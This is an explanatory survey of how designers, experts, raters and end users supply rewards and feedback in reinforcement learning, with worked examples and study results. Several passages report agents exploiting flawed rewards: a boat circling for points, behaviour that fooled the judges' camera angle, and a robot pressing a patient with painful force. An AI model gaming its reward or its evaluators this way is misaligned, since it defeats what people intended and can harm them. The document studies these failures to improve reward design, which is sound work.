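# Who Gives the Feedback in Reinforcement Learning: Expert Designers, Paid Raters and End Users

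## What feedback does in reinforcement learning, and who can give it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what it has just done. For a household robot, the state might be a set of camera images and sensor readings, and an action might be anything from turning one joint to carrying a cup to the kitchen. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

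The formula that produces the scores is the *reward function*. In the notation of Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the return of a whole run of behaviour is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and the agent's goal has no other source. If the reward function counts only minutes, the robot will learn to be quick, even in a house where everyone would rather have had quiet.

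Taylor (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that reinforcement learning depends on people even when the finished agent works alone. Somebody has to decide which actions are available, what the agent can observe and what earns reward. In easy cases a person can write the reward function in one line. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. Outside games, the person writing the function has to foresee obstacles and settle trade-offs between goals, and an omission can lead the agent to behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.

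The alternative is to learn the reward function from people's judgements. In a *preference comparison*, a person watches two clips of the robot, or reads two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. A program then fits a *reward model*, a reward function learned from such judgements instead of written by hand, and trains the policy against it. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as a loop in which the agent produces behaviour, the system picks pairs to ask about, a person answers, the reward model changes to fit the answers, and the policy trains on the new scores. The person need not be present throughout, because the reward model supplies scores between answers. The number of answers ranges from tens in small studies to millions in the largest.

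### From choices to rewards

A preference comparison contains no number, so the program needs an assumption about how a person's choices relate to the rewards behind them. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians proposed in 1952. With a coefficient β added, it reads:

P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two behaviours, as the person judges them. If they are equal, the probability that the person picks A is one half. If A is better, the probability rises above one half, and β determines how fast. If A is better by 2 points, the person picks A about 55% of the time with β = 0.1, about 88% with β = 1, and almost always with β = 5. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that tests learning methods on simulated teachers, notes that the teacher answers at random when β = 0 and never errs as β grows without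 limit.

Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient, but *reliability* is a plainer name, since a low value may mean only that the person was tired or in a hurry. Kaufmann and colleagues explain the formula by supposing that a person perceives the value of each option with some random error and chooses whichever looks better. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. The program then searches for the reward function that makes the collected answers most probable.

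Because β multiplies the difference in reward, a person with twice the β and half the difference gives the same pattern of answers. Someone who picks A six times in ten may barely care which behaviour the agent adopts, or may care a lot but answer carelessly, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. To estimate β, a researcher needs some questions whose right answers are already known. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this infeasible for most tasks, and it seems hardest for questions of personal taste. In practice, the usual model sets β to 1 for everyone.

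The parameter β also leaves out systematic errors, which, unlike the random errors it describes, don't average out over many answers. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an agent that learned behaviour that looked right only from the human judges' camera angle. More answers from the same judges, however careful, would have confirmed the error. *B-Pref* therefore gives its simulated teachers other faults besides a low β, such as short-sightedness, which makes the end of a clip count for more than the beginning.

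The same formula also applies to feedback other than comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat nearly every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when the person never sees all the options listed. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses one way of doing it from all the possible ways, and someone who switches a robot off chooses that over letting it continue. Writing a reward function by hand is also a choice, from the many functions the designer could have written. On this view, the reward function is fallible evidence of what people want, just as a rater's click is. The most useful kind of evidence depends on who gives it. Kaufmann and colleagues cite experiments in which demonstrations carried more information than comparisons when the person was highly reliable, but comparisons were the better choice when the person was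 less reliable.

### Who gives feedback, and what they know

Four roles recur in this work. A *designer* has technical knowledge of the learning system and specifies its reward or training. A *domain expert* knows the task well, as a physician knows diagnosis, but does not need to know machine learning. A *rater* is paid to judge the agent's outputs according to instructions, and may also be a domain expert. An *end user* uses the agent for their own purposes and is affected by its behaviour.

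These roles matter because good feedback draws on three kinds of knowledge that one person seldom has together, and more of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. The first is how the learning system works, for instance whether pressing the "bad" button counts against the robot's last movement or against everything it did in the past minute. The second is what the task requires, such as which cleaning fluid will ruin a wooden floor. The third is what a particular person wants, which a skilled engineer or a master cleaner may know no better than a stranger does.

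In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) classify people in more detail. Their paper is about explaining machine-learning systems to people, not how people train them, but describing those people poses much the same problem. They separate formal knowledge (theory from textbooks), instrumental knowledge (skill with tools) and personal knowledge (lived experience and values), and classify each by whether it concerns machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the wider setting. They object to ranking people on one line from novice to expert because this leaves out what people know from experience. They also object to broad labels such as "end users", which may cover both a doctor and a patient using a diagnostic tool, though the two differ greatly in medical knowledge and need different things from it.

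One person can hold several roles. A physician paid to grade a language model's medical answers is both a rater and a domain expert, and becomes an end user when using the same model in the clinic. A designer who takes their robot home becomes an end user too, but has first-hand knowledge of only one household's wishes. Suresh and colleagues point out that people's needs also change within a role as they become familiar with a system.

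The roles tend to enter at different stages. Taylor divides a project into five phases, from identifying the problem to maintaining the finished system, while *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff et al., 2024) divides it into four. Three stages are enough to explain who gives feedback: specification, when people decide what the agent should achieve; training, when it learns; and deployment, when it works for its users.

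| Role | What the person usually knows | Usual point of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | How the learning system works | Specification |
| Domain expert | What the task requires | Specification, as adviser; training, as demonstrator or judge |
| Rater | The instructions, and the task if also a domain expert | Training |
| End user | What he or she wants | Deployment |

Exceptions are common. In the traditional picture, an engineer designs the reward function and the learning algorithm, then leaves the agent alone except for debugging. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the counterexample of a robot learning household chores, whose engineers may well step in during training to stop it from breaking things or hurting someone. End users can also get involved early. Helping the agent learn is the only phase in Taylor's scheme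 in which all five of his groups, from business staff to laypeople, are useful. The groups can help in different ways. A pilot can demonstrate how to fly a plane, while a layperson can say whether a flight went well or which of two flights went better.

In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, which covers robots that learn by interacting with people, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) assume that the teacher knows something about the task but may not know robotics, machine learning or how to teach. They list who should teach a robot, and when, as an open problem in the field. They raise the possibility that a service provider and its customer could each adjust different parts of the robot's behaviour.

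### Differences among end users

The term "end user" covers a wide range of people. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi surveyed research in robotics, game AI and human-computer interaction, and identified three features a designer can use to describe the expected user of an agent that learns interactively.

A person's knowledge of the task affects how good their feedback is, how much of it they give and how late it comes. Someone who does not know the task well may be unable to demonstrate it or advise the agent on its next action, but may still be able to press a button for "good" or "bad". People also differ in their preferred teaching strategy. Some would rather show the agent what to do and others would rather comment on what it has done, so the designer has to choose a type of feedback that suits them. Safety concerns are about how severe the consequences of the agent's mistakes would be. When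 an error could damage property or injure someone, users become less willing to interact with the agent at all, and their feedback gets scarcer and worse.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi offer this as a guide for matching types of feedback to types of user. They drew it from earlier studies but did not test it as a whole, and they knew of no formal model of users in the field. The guide describes users as teachers. None of its three features covers what the user wants the agent to do, so two people with the same profile may still need agents that behave differently.

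### A robot with two plans

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a household robot that has learned its general skills before delivery and must still learn its new owners' preferences, such as where things go and what to avoid. A small invented case shows why the earlier training cannot supply these. Suppose that a designer gives a cleaning robot this reward function:

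reward = −(minutes) − w × (noise)

Lower is better for both terms, and w is the weight on noise. The robot has two plans for the living room. Plan A takes 10 minutes and makes 40 points of noise, while Plan B takes 16 minutes and makes 10 points.

| Weight on noise | Reward of plan A | Reward of plan B | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1 (the designer's) | −10 − 4 = −14 | −16 − 1 = −17 | A |
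| w = 0.2 | −10 − 8 = −18 | −16 − 2 = −18 | Tie |
| w = 0.5 (the user's) | −10 − 20 = −30 | −16 − 5 = −21 | B |

The weight w is the number of extra minutes a person will accept to avoid one point of noise. Plan B takes 6 more minutes but makes 30 fewer points of noise, so it is the better plan when 30w exceeds 6, or when w is above 0.2. The designer who set w at 0.1 made no technical mistake, and further training would only make the robot more consistent in choosing the plan this user dislikes. The designer knows how to write the formula, and a professional cleaner, the domain expert here, could correct the estimate of 16 minutes or point out that the formula ignores wet floors. But only the user in the next room knows how much the noise bothers them, and therefore what w should be.

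Few users could say that their weight on noise is 0.5, but most could hear both plans and say which they prefer. At that weight, B is better by 9 points, so under the choice formula a user with β = 1 picks B 99.99% of the time, and a distracted user with β = 0.1 picks it only 71% of the time. Even a fully reliable answer shows only that w is above 0.2, so w could be 0.21 or 5. Jeon and colleagues describe each comparison as a cut through the space of possible reward functions that discards everything on one side, so the robot would need to ask about other trade-offs to narrow the range. The wording or order of those questions can also change the answers, because people partly construct their preferences while answering, according to psychological research cited by Kaufmann and colleagues.

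## How designers write a reward, and how it goes wrong

A designer who writes a reward function by hand usually works in a loop. They choose *features*, the measurable quantities the reward counts, like the cleaning robot's minutes and noise. They give each feature a weight, train an agent on the weighted sum, watch what it does, and adjust the features or weights if they dislike the result. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe this loop for a self-driving car. The engineer picks representative traffic scenes and writes a reward that produces good driving in all of them. When test drives reveal a scene where that reward produces bad driving, the engineer revises it and tests again. This can continue after the car is in use, since nobody can foresee every road layout.

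Designers normally write reward functions by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

The designer is trying to remove *reward misspecification*, a mismatch between the behaviour that scores best and the behaviour the designer wanted. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi give the example of an agent in a boat race that never reached the finish, because hitting targets along the track earned more points. A better learning algorithm would only have hit the targets more efficiently. The AI company DeepMind (2020) attributes behaviour like this to the way people specify the task, not to any flaw in the algorithm.

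One remedy is to reward only the outcome, with 1 for finishing the race and 0 for anything else. Such a reward is *sparse*, so an untrained boat may never earn it by luck and would then have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards along the way, a practice known as *reward shaping*. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the true reward and F is the designer's extra reward for behaviour that seems to lead towards the goal.

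Hints can create misspecifications of their own. Suppose the boat earns 1 point for every metre it moves towards the finish and loses nothing for moving away. It can then circle forever, and a lap with 10 metres of approach earns 10 points. A safe form of shaping avoids this by giving every state s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and rewarding only the change:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. If the potential is minus the distance to the finish and γ is 1, the boat gains 10 points on the approach and loses them on the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, but most designers don't use it.

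### Rewards for self-driving cars

A reward for driving might count many things, including progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passengers' comfort and the effect on everyone else on the road. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents and examined 10 of them closely, largely by writing to their authors. The eight groups that explained how they chose their reward function had all written a weighted sum, then changed the weights or features until the agent drove acceptably. Only 1 of the 10 papers fully stated its problem by giving the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a drive and the length of a time step.

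At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Some designers rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and others penalised it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined 10 of the papers closely. Eight of these used shaping, and none of the eight separated the hints from the true reward, so a reader could not tell whether a car that drove badly had failed to learn or had learned what its reward encouraged.

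Knox and colleagues then compared the total reward of two cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate this for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score.

The other two had a subtler fault, which shows up when we ask how much risk of a crash the reward makes worth taking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which a safe arrival earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If p is the probability of arriving safely, driving and staying parked are equally good when

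10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. An agent with this reward does better to drive than to stay parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. To bring that down to one trip in 10,000, the designer would have to set the crash at about −100,000. Knox and colleagues calculated the same threshold for all nine reward functions, and none demanded safer driving than they estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest of the nine, driving would still have been worthwhile for an agent that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply, and all were research projects, so the result is not a measure of commercial cars.

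Knox and colleagues accept that a huge penalty can teach a beginner never to leave the parking space. They suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer has to write down the true value first, a step that designers who work by trial and error tend to skip. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error legitimate for tuning hints that are kept separate from the true reward, and for revising the true reward when watching the agent has changed the designer's view of what the task requires.

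### What experts get wrong in a small task

Nobody has the correct reward function for driving, so the audit could only catch gross errors. Booth and colleagues studied reward design in a game small enough for them to check every answer. They recruited 30 people, mostly doctoral students, from four American research universities. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and to train the best agent they could.

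The game, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, and the aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A simple, correct reward function gives 1 for any step on which the agent is not hungry and 0 for the rest. Every algorithm the experts could choose was able to learn from this reward, but 97% of the experts added hints.

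Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to express the task. For at least one placement of the food and water, the best policy under their reward left the agent hungry more often than the best policy under the correct one. Booth and colleagues recorded what the participants said as they worked and traced most of these failures to one habit. Of the experts, 83% treated the four numbers as a ranking of how good each condition is to be in. One explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and the other two lie in between, and chose these values:

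| Agent's condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. For a rough estimate, suppose the food is 9 steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. On a good trip the agent walks 9 steps while hungry (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for 10 steps until it gets thirsty (10 × 1 = 10), and walks 9 steps back, hungry and thirsty (9 × −1 = −9). It earns 3.7 points in 28 steps. Staying at the water for those 28 steps would earn up to 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 points, or about 4.8 if the agent were thirsty a tenth of the time. Most trips go worse, since the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty only 39% of the time. The designer ranked the conditions sensibly, but the agent adds rewards up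 over time, so a small reward that it can collect on every step outweighs a large one that requires a long walk. Only 30% of the experts mentioned this accumulation.

Trial and error caused a different problem, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. The experts tried about four reward functions each and judged them by how well an agent learned with the algorithm they happened to be using. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of these reward functions with three standard algorithms. They could assess the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward function did far better than the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. One person's discarded function led to about 138,000 well-fed steps during training, and their submitted one led to about 1,000. The test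 is strict, because one better result with any of the three algorithms counts against the designer, who may never have meant to use that algorithm.

Booth and colleagues also ran computer experiments, which are harder to dismiss. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked the functions again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With one reward function, agents accumulated about 232,000 well-fed steps under one common algorithm and 107 under another. A designer who sees an agent learn well therefore knows that the reward works with that algorithm, but knows very little about the reward alone. Booth and colleagues advise designers to write two reward functions, one that defines the problem and stays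 fixed, and another that helps the agent learn and can be tuned freely. All of this evidence comes from a single game, but it is hard to see why designers would do better on larger tasks where no one can check the answer.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If experts often write rewards that differ from what they mean, a learning system should not take the written reward literally. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the written reward as evidence about the one the designer intended. Designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so a program can work backwards from the written reward and those situations to the intentions that would explain it. This reasoning resembles the choice formula for preference comparisons.

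In the notation of He and Dragan, w̃ stands for the weights that the designer wrote, w* for the weights they intended, and M₁ to Mₙ for the environments they considered. The program first computes ξᵢ, the best behaviour in environment Mᵢ under the written weights. It then scores that behaviour with a candidate for the intended weights, and assumes that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × [R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξₙ)])

where R is the total reward under w*, the sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is again the person's reliability. Finally, it applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each candidate:

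P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*) × P(w*)

The last term is the probability that the program gave to that candidate beforehand.

Suppose the cleaning robot's designer had to choose either 0.1 or 0.5 as the weight on noise, and that β is 1. They wrote 0.1, which leads to the quick and noisy plan A in the living room. If they meant 0.1, plan A scores −14 and plan B −17, and the formula gives a 95% probability that they would write 0.1. If they meant 0.5, the scores are −30 and −21, and the probability that they would write 0.1 is about 1 in 8,000. So if the designer had the living room in mind, the program can infer with near certainty that they meant 0.1.

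But suppose they had looked only at a hallway that the robot can clean in one way. Both weights lead to the same behaviour there, so the written reward is no evidence for either weight. A program that began with even odds on the two weights still has even odds when the robot reaches the living room. Averaged over both weights, plan A is worth −22 and plan B −19, so the robot chooses B. If it had taken the written weight literally, it would have chosen A and risked the −30. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe the general effect as risk aversion in unfamiliar situations, and report that the original experiments found less exploitation of faulty rewards.

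He and Dragan have the program search for the gaps. After each version of the reward, it searches a large collection of simulated environments for the one where the designer's next answer would most reduce its uncertainty about w*. This is usually an edge case in which the current reward produces bad behaviour. The designer sees it during development, when a mistake does little harm, and revises the reward. He and Dragan tested the method with simulated designers and robotics experts on a simplified driving task, in which a car has to merge into the leftmost lane past obstacles and other vehicles. They report that it found harder test scenes and sped up the design process. The method needs a simulator, and because the program can only propose environments from the collection, the collection has to include the kinds of situation the car will meet later, such as icy roads.

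The results from Hungry-Thirsty support this approach but also show its limits. Twenty-five of the 30 experts wrote a reward that worked when food and water were close together, but only 14 wrote one that also worked when they were far apart. So at least 11 experts wrote a reward that was right for some environments and wrong for others, as inverse reward design assumes. The other five wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts. Under the formula, such a reward can only be a careless slip (a low β), but the experts who ranked the four conditions were following a consistent but mistaken idea of what the numbers do. Booth and colleagues suggest building this kind of systematic error into the inference. A similar inference can estimate a single user's weights.

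### When the designer works for someone else

The experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study knew what the task was. Many designers have to learn the task from someone else, such as a chemical engineer who knows how a plant should run but has never written a reward function. Muslimani and colleagues describe how the domain expert states preferences and constraints and the designer turns them into a formula. The designer can then misunderstand both the expert and the learning algorithm, and the expert cannot read the formula to check it.

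Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* gives the designer a way to check without training an agent. The expert compares pairs of behaviours and says which is better in each. The program computes the total reward of the same behaviours and counts how often the two orderings match:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the expert and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only for the expert. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

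The driving example shows how it works. Take four options: a safe arrival, staying parked, a crash, and a risky drive that ends in a crash one time in ten. They form six pairs. Suppose the expert ranks the safe arrival first, then staying parked, then the risky drive, then the crash. With 10 points for a safe arrival and −50 for a crash, the risky drive is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which puts it above staying parked, against the expert's judgement. The designer can now try harsher penalties:

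| Reward for a crash | Value of the risky drive | Agree / disagree / tie | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 / 1 / 0 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 1 |

A perfect score shows only that the reward function fits the pairs the expert has judged. With the reward for a crash set at −100, driving still earns more on average than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in eleven ends in a crash, a tradeoff the expert would surely reject if asked. The formula also weights every pair equally, so an error about passengers' comfort lowers the score as much as an error about a collision.

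In a first study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, with and without the coefficient. With the coefficient, their rate of choosing reward functions that led to good policies rose by 41%, their reported mental workload fell by a factor of 1.5, and 82% preferred having it.

Writing a reward function is harder than choosing between finished ones, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to touch down on a landing pad. One of the researchers, acting as the domain expert, had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of those pairs. Everyone could see each clip's total reward, which updated whenever they changed the weights. Six people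 also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's rewards. The six also reported about 30% less workload.

With groups of five and six, the averages are very uncertain (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points), and the difference is barely statistically significant. The result is still interesting because the five people without the coefficient could have counted the agreements themselves. The coefficient probably helped because a single number makes it easier to see whether the last change was an improvement. It did little to shorten the work, since people with it adjusted their weights 44 times on average and people without it 50 times.

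That led Muslimani and colleagues to have a program do the adjusting. They replaced the count of agreements with a smooth approximation, in which each pair adds tanh(α × difference in total reward) if the reward function ranks the pair as the expert did and subtracts it if not. The constant α sets how sharply the score responds to small differences. Because tanh never exceeds 1, a single pair that the expert mislabelled cannot dominate the result. In three simulated tasks, this method matched or beat the standard way of fitting a reward model to comparisons, and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 it captured different driving styles more distinctly. A designer who uses it no longer tunes weights, but in Lunar Lander, where the program fits weights to given features, somebody still has to choose those features, and no set of weights can make up for a missing one.

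### Reward code from language models

Another way to spare the designer work is to have a large language model write the reward function, as in systems such as Eureka and REvolve. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study, implements 14 such methods in a common framework. In a typical method, the language model receives a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code, and writes several reward functions in Python. The system discards any that fail to run and trains an agent on each of the others. It then measures the agents' performance, keeps the best reward function or a few of the best, and sends the results back to the language model for another round. In one run of Eureka on a simulated button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight reward functions. The agent trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time,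 while the agent trained on the worst never succeeded.

Using a language model to write rewards is still trial and error, but a computer runs the trials. The study reports that these rewards typically far surpass those that people write. It compared six published methods on four groups of simulated tasks. REvolve did best overall, and the other five were hard to tell apart. Only four of 30 design choices clearly helped, all of them simple, such as keeping the best version of the agent from each training run. Later rounds brought less and less improvement. The study's explanation is that most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusts the weights, much as human designers do.

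People who can't program can now help design a reward by describing the task and judging the results. In REvolve, human preferences between trained agents determine which reward functions are kept, and a system for Gran Turismo collects human comments on the selected agent. Somebody with technical skill still has to supply the simulator. Eureka and similar methods also rank candidate reward functions by a benchmark score, so a designer must already have written a measure of success.

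The person's judgement of the result now matters more, because nobody may have thought through the reward formula. Two of the study's researchers watched recordings of trained agents and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. On simple robot-arm tasks, their completion ratings correlated closely with the benchmark score (0.78). The correlation fell to 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient, and to 0.26 for humanoid robots. Nine humanoid agents earned more than 75% of the available score, but the raters found all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards could earn a comparable score. Another agent scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

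The study had only two raters, both from the research team, but it doesn't take a large panel to see that a robot is hopping backwards. The itch-scratching robot is more worrying because video doesn't show how much force it uses. A nurse who watched the clip might have approved it. To judge such a robot, a person has to know that force matters and ask for the force reading, which takes knowledge of the task rather than of programming.

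### What programming skill does not supply

Language models take over the coding, so it is useful to know how well people do when coding is no obstacle. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) recruited 48 computer science students who could program and had taken AI courses, but had little or no practical experience with reinforcement learning. Each student wrote functions to help an agent learn one of three games, with 45 minutes for each kind of function.

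One kind of function was a shaping reward. Another was a similarity function, which specifies how alike two situations are so that what the agent learns in one partly carries over to the other. In soccer, for example, a student might treat a position and its mirror image as similar. The third was a state abstraction, which merges situations so that the agent cannot distinguish them. Rosenfeld and colleagues counted a function as helpful if the agent did better with it than a basic agent did without it, during training or at the end.

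| Game (16 students each) | Similarity function helped | State abstraction helped | Shaping reward helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated soccer | 12 | 3 | Same for everyone |
| Pursuit | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Super Mario | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Pursuit, in which two predators chase a prey across a grid, suited shaping rewards very well. Fourteen of the 16 students rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey. Agents using the students' shaping rewards averaged about 45 steps per catch during training, compared with 144 for the basic agent. Rewarding Mario for moving right, towards the princess, is a similar idea in Super Mario, but it works badly because he also has to avoid enemies and gaps and collect coins. Of the 48 functions students wrote for Mario, 34 made the agent no better or worse.

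Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the time limit was the main cause. A test run in Mario took up to half a minute, compared with a few seconds in the other games, and students said they could have improved their agents with more time. An expert who worked on Mario without a limit also reported needing much longer than the experts on the other two games. The study cannot separate the effect of the game's difficulty from that of the time limit. If a language model had written the code, the students would have had time for more attempts, but they would still have had to wait for each test and work out why Mario kept dying.

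The students were also poor judges of which method suited each game. In Mario, they rated similarity functions the most appropriate of the three methods, at 8.3 out of 10, but 13 of their 16 similarity functions failed. In Pursuit, they rated similarity functions the least appropriate, but 14 of 16 helped.

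## How people without technical training teach an agent directly

The students who wrote helper functions for Mario could program, but people who can't program can also teach an agent by watching it and pressing a button for "good" or "bad". The agent can change its behaviour while the person watches. The simplest method counts each press as reward, so the person replaces the reward function. This works only if people praise and blame an agent the way a reward function would.

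### Teaching a robot to bake

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested this assumption with a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie is a simulated robot that has to learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them with a spoon, moving the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt.

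Eighteen people taught the robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. At any moment they could use the mouse to send a score between −1 and 1, and they could click on an object to show that the score was about it. According to the instructions, the scores were feedback, and participants could not tell Sophie what to do. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone, and all but one succeeded. Not all were novices, and they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, with a wide spread.

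The robot learned by Q-learning, a standard method that stores a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, as an estimate of the total reward that will follow. After each action the program updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available there, and α sets the size of the update. In the kitchen α was 0.3 and γ was 0.75. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the robot has just put down the spoon. A teacher then clicks on the empty bowl and sends a score of 1, meaning "take this next". The formula adds 0.3 to the estimate for putting down the spoon and leaves the estimate for picking up the bowl at 0.

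Fifteen of the 18 people gave a reward to the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, where no past action could have earned praise. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific scores to the object the robot had last used. In interviews, many said they were trying to show the robot what to use next.

Participants also praised more than they criticised. On average 69.8% of their scores were positive, and most people leaned this way even in the first quarter of training, when the robot had done little to earn praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have stopped criticising it because criticism had no visible effect. Participants also gave more feedback as training went on, because they had begun to see that it worked. This timing did not suit Q-learning, which benefits more from early rewards.

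Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed three changes to the agent. The first gave guidance its own channel, so that right-clicking an object just before the robot acted made it choose an action involving that object. The second made the robot show uncertainty by looking from one object to another when several actions seemed equally good. The third made it respond to criticism by undoing its last action where possible, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) ran a second user study with an agent that accepted guidance, and found significant improvements on several measures of learning. The guidance channel suited people's habits, but it also carried more information, since a click on the bowl narrows down the next action far more than a score does. Some of the gain would therefore probably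 have come from any teacher who knew the recipe.

Giving people a separate channel for encouragement can also make their scores cleaner. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) report in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that people used the scoring channel less for encouragement when they had a button just for that.

### Praise that adds up

An agent that counts praise as reward can go wrong in the same way as the boat that circled for points. Suppose a teacher gives a robot 1 point for each of three steps towards the door and takes away 1 point when it steps back to where it began. Each lap earns the robot 2 points, even though the teacher judged every step correctly. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues note that earlier research often found such cycles when programs treated human feedback as reward (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017).

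*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which a press counted as 0.5 or −0.5 and silence as 0. The agent learned useful behaviour from consistent feedback, but its behaviour got worse as the feedback became less consistent. According to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), earlier studies had shown that an agent learns more efficiently when it uses such criticism as information about its policy. The three best-known algorithms of this sort are based on different interpretations of "good".

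### TAMER: feedback as a judgement to predict

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2009 as a way for a person to teach a program by scoring its actions. The program learns to predict the score the person would give each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest predicted score. It does not add up future scores, so it gains nothing by walking in circles to collect more praise. Ignoring future scores is reasonable if the teacher has already considered where each action leads. A person who says "good" when a robot picks up a bowl already knows that the bowl is needed to make a cake, so the program doesn't have to work out what the bowl is for.

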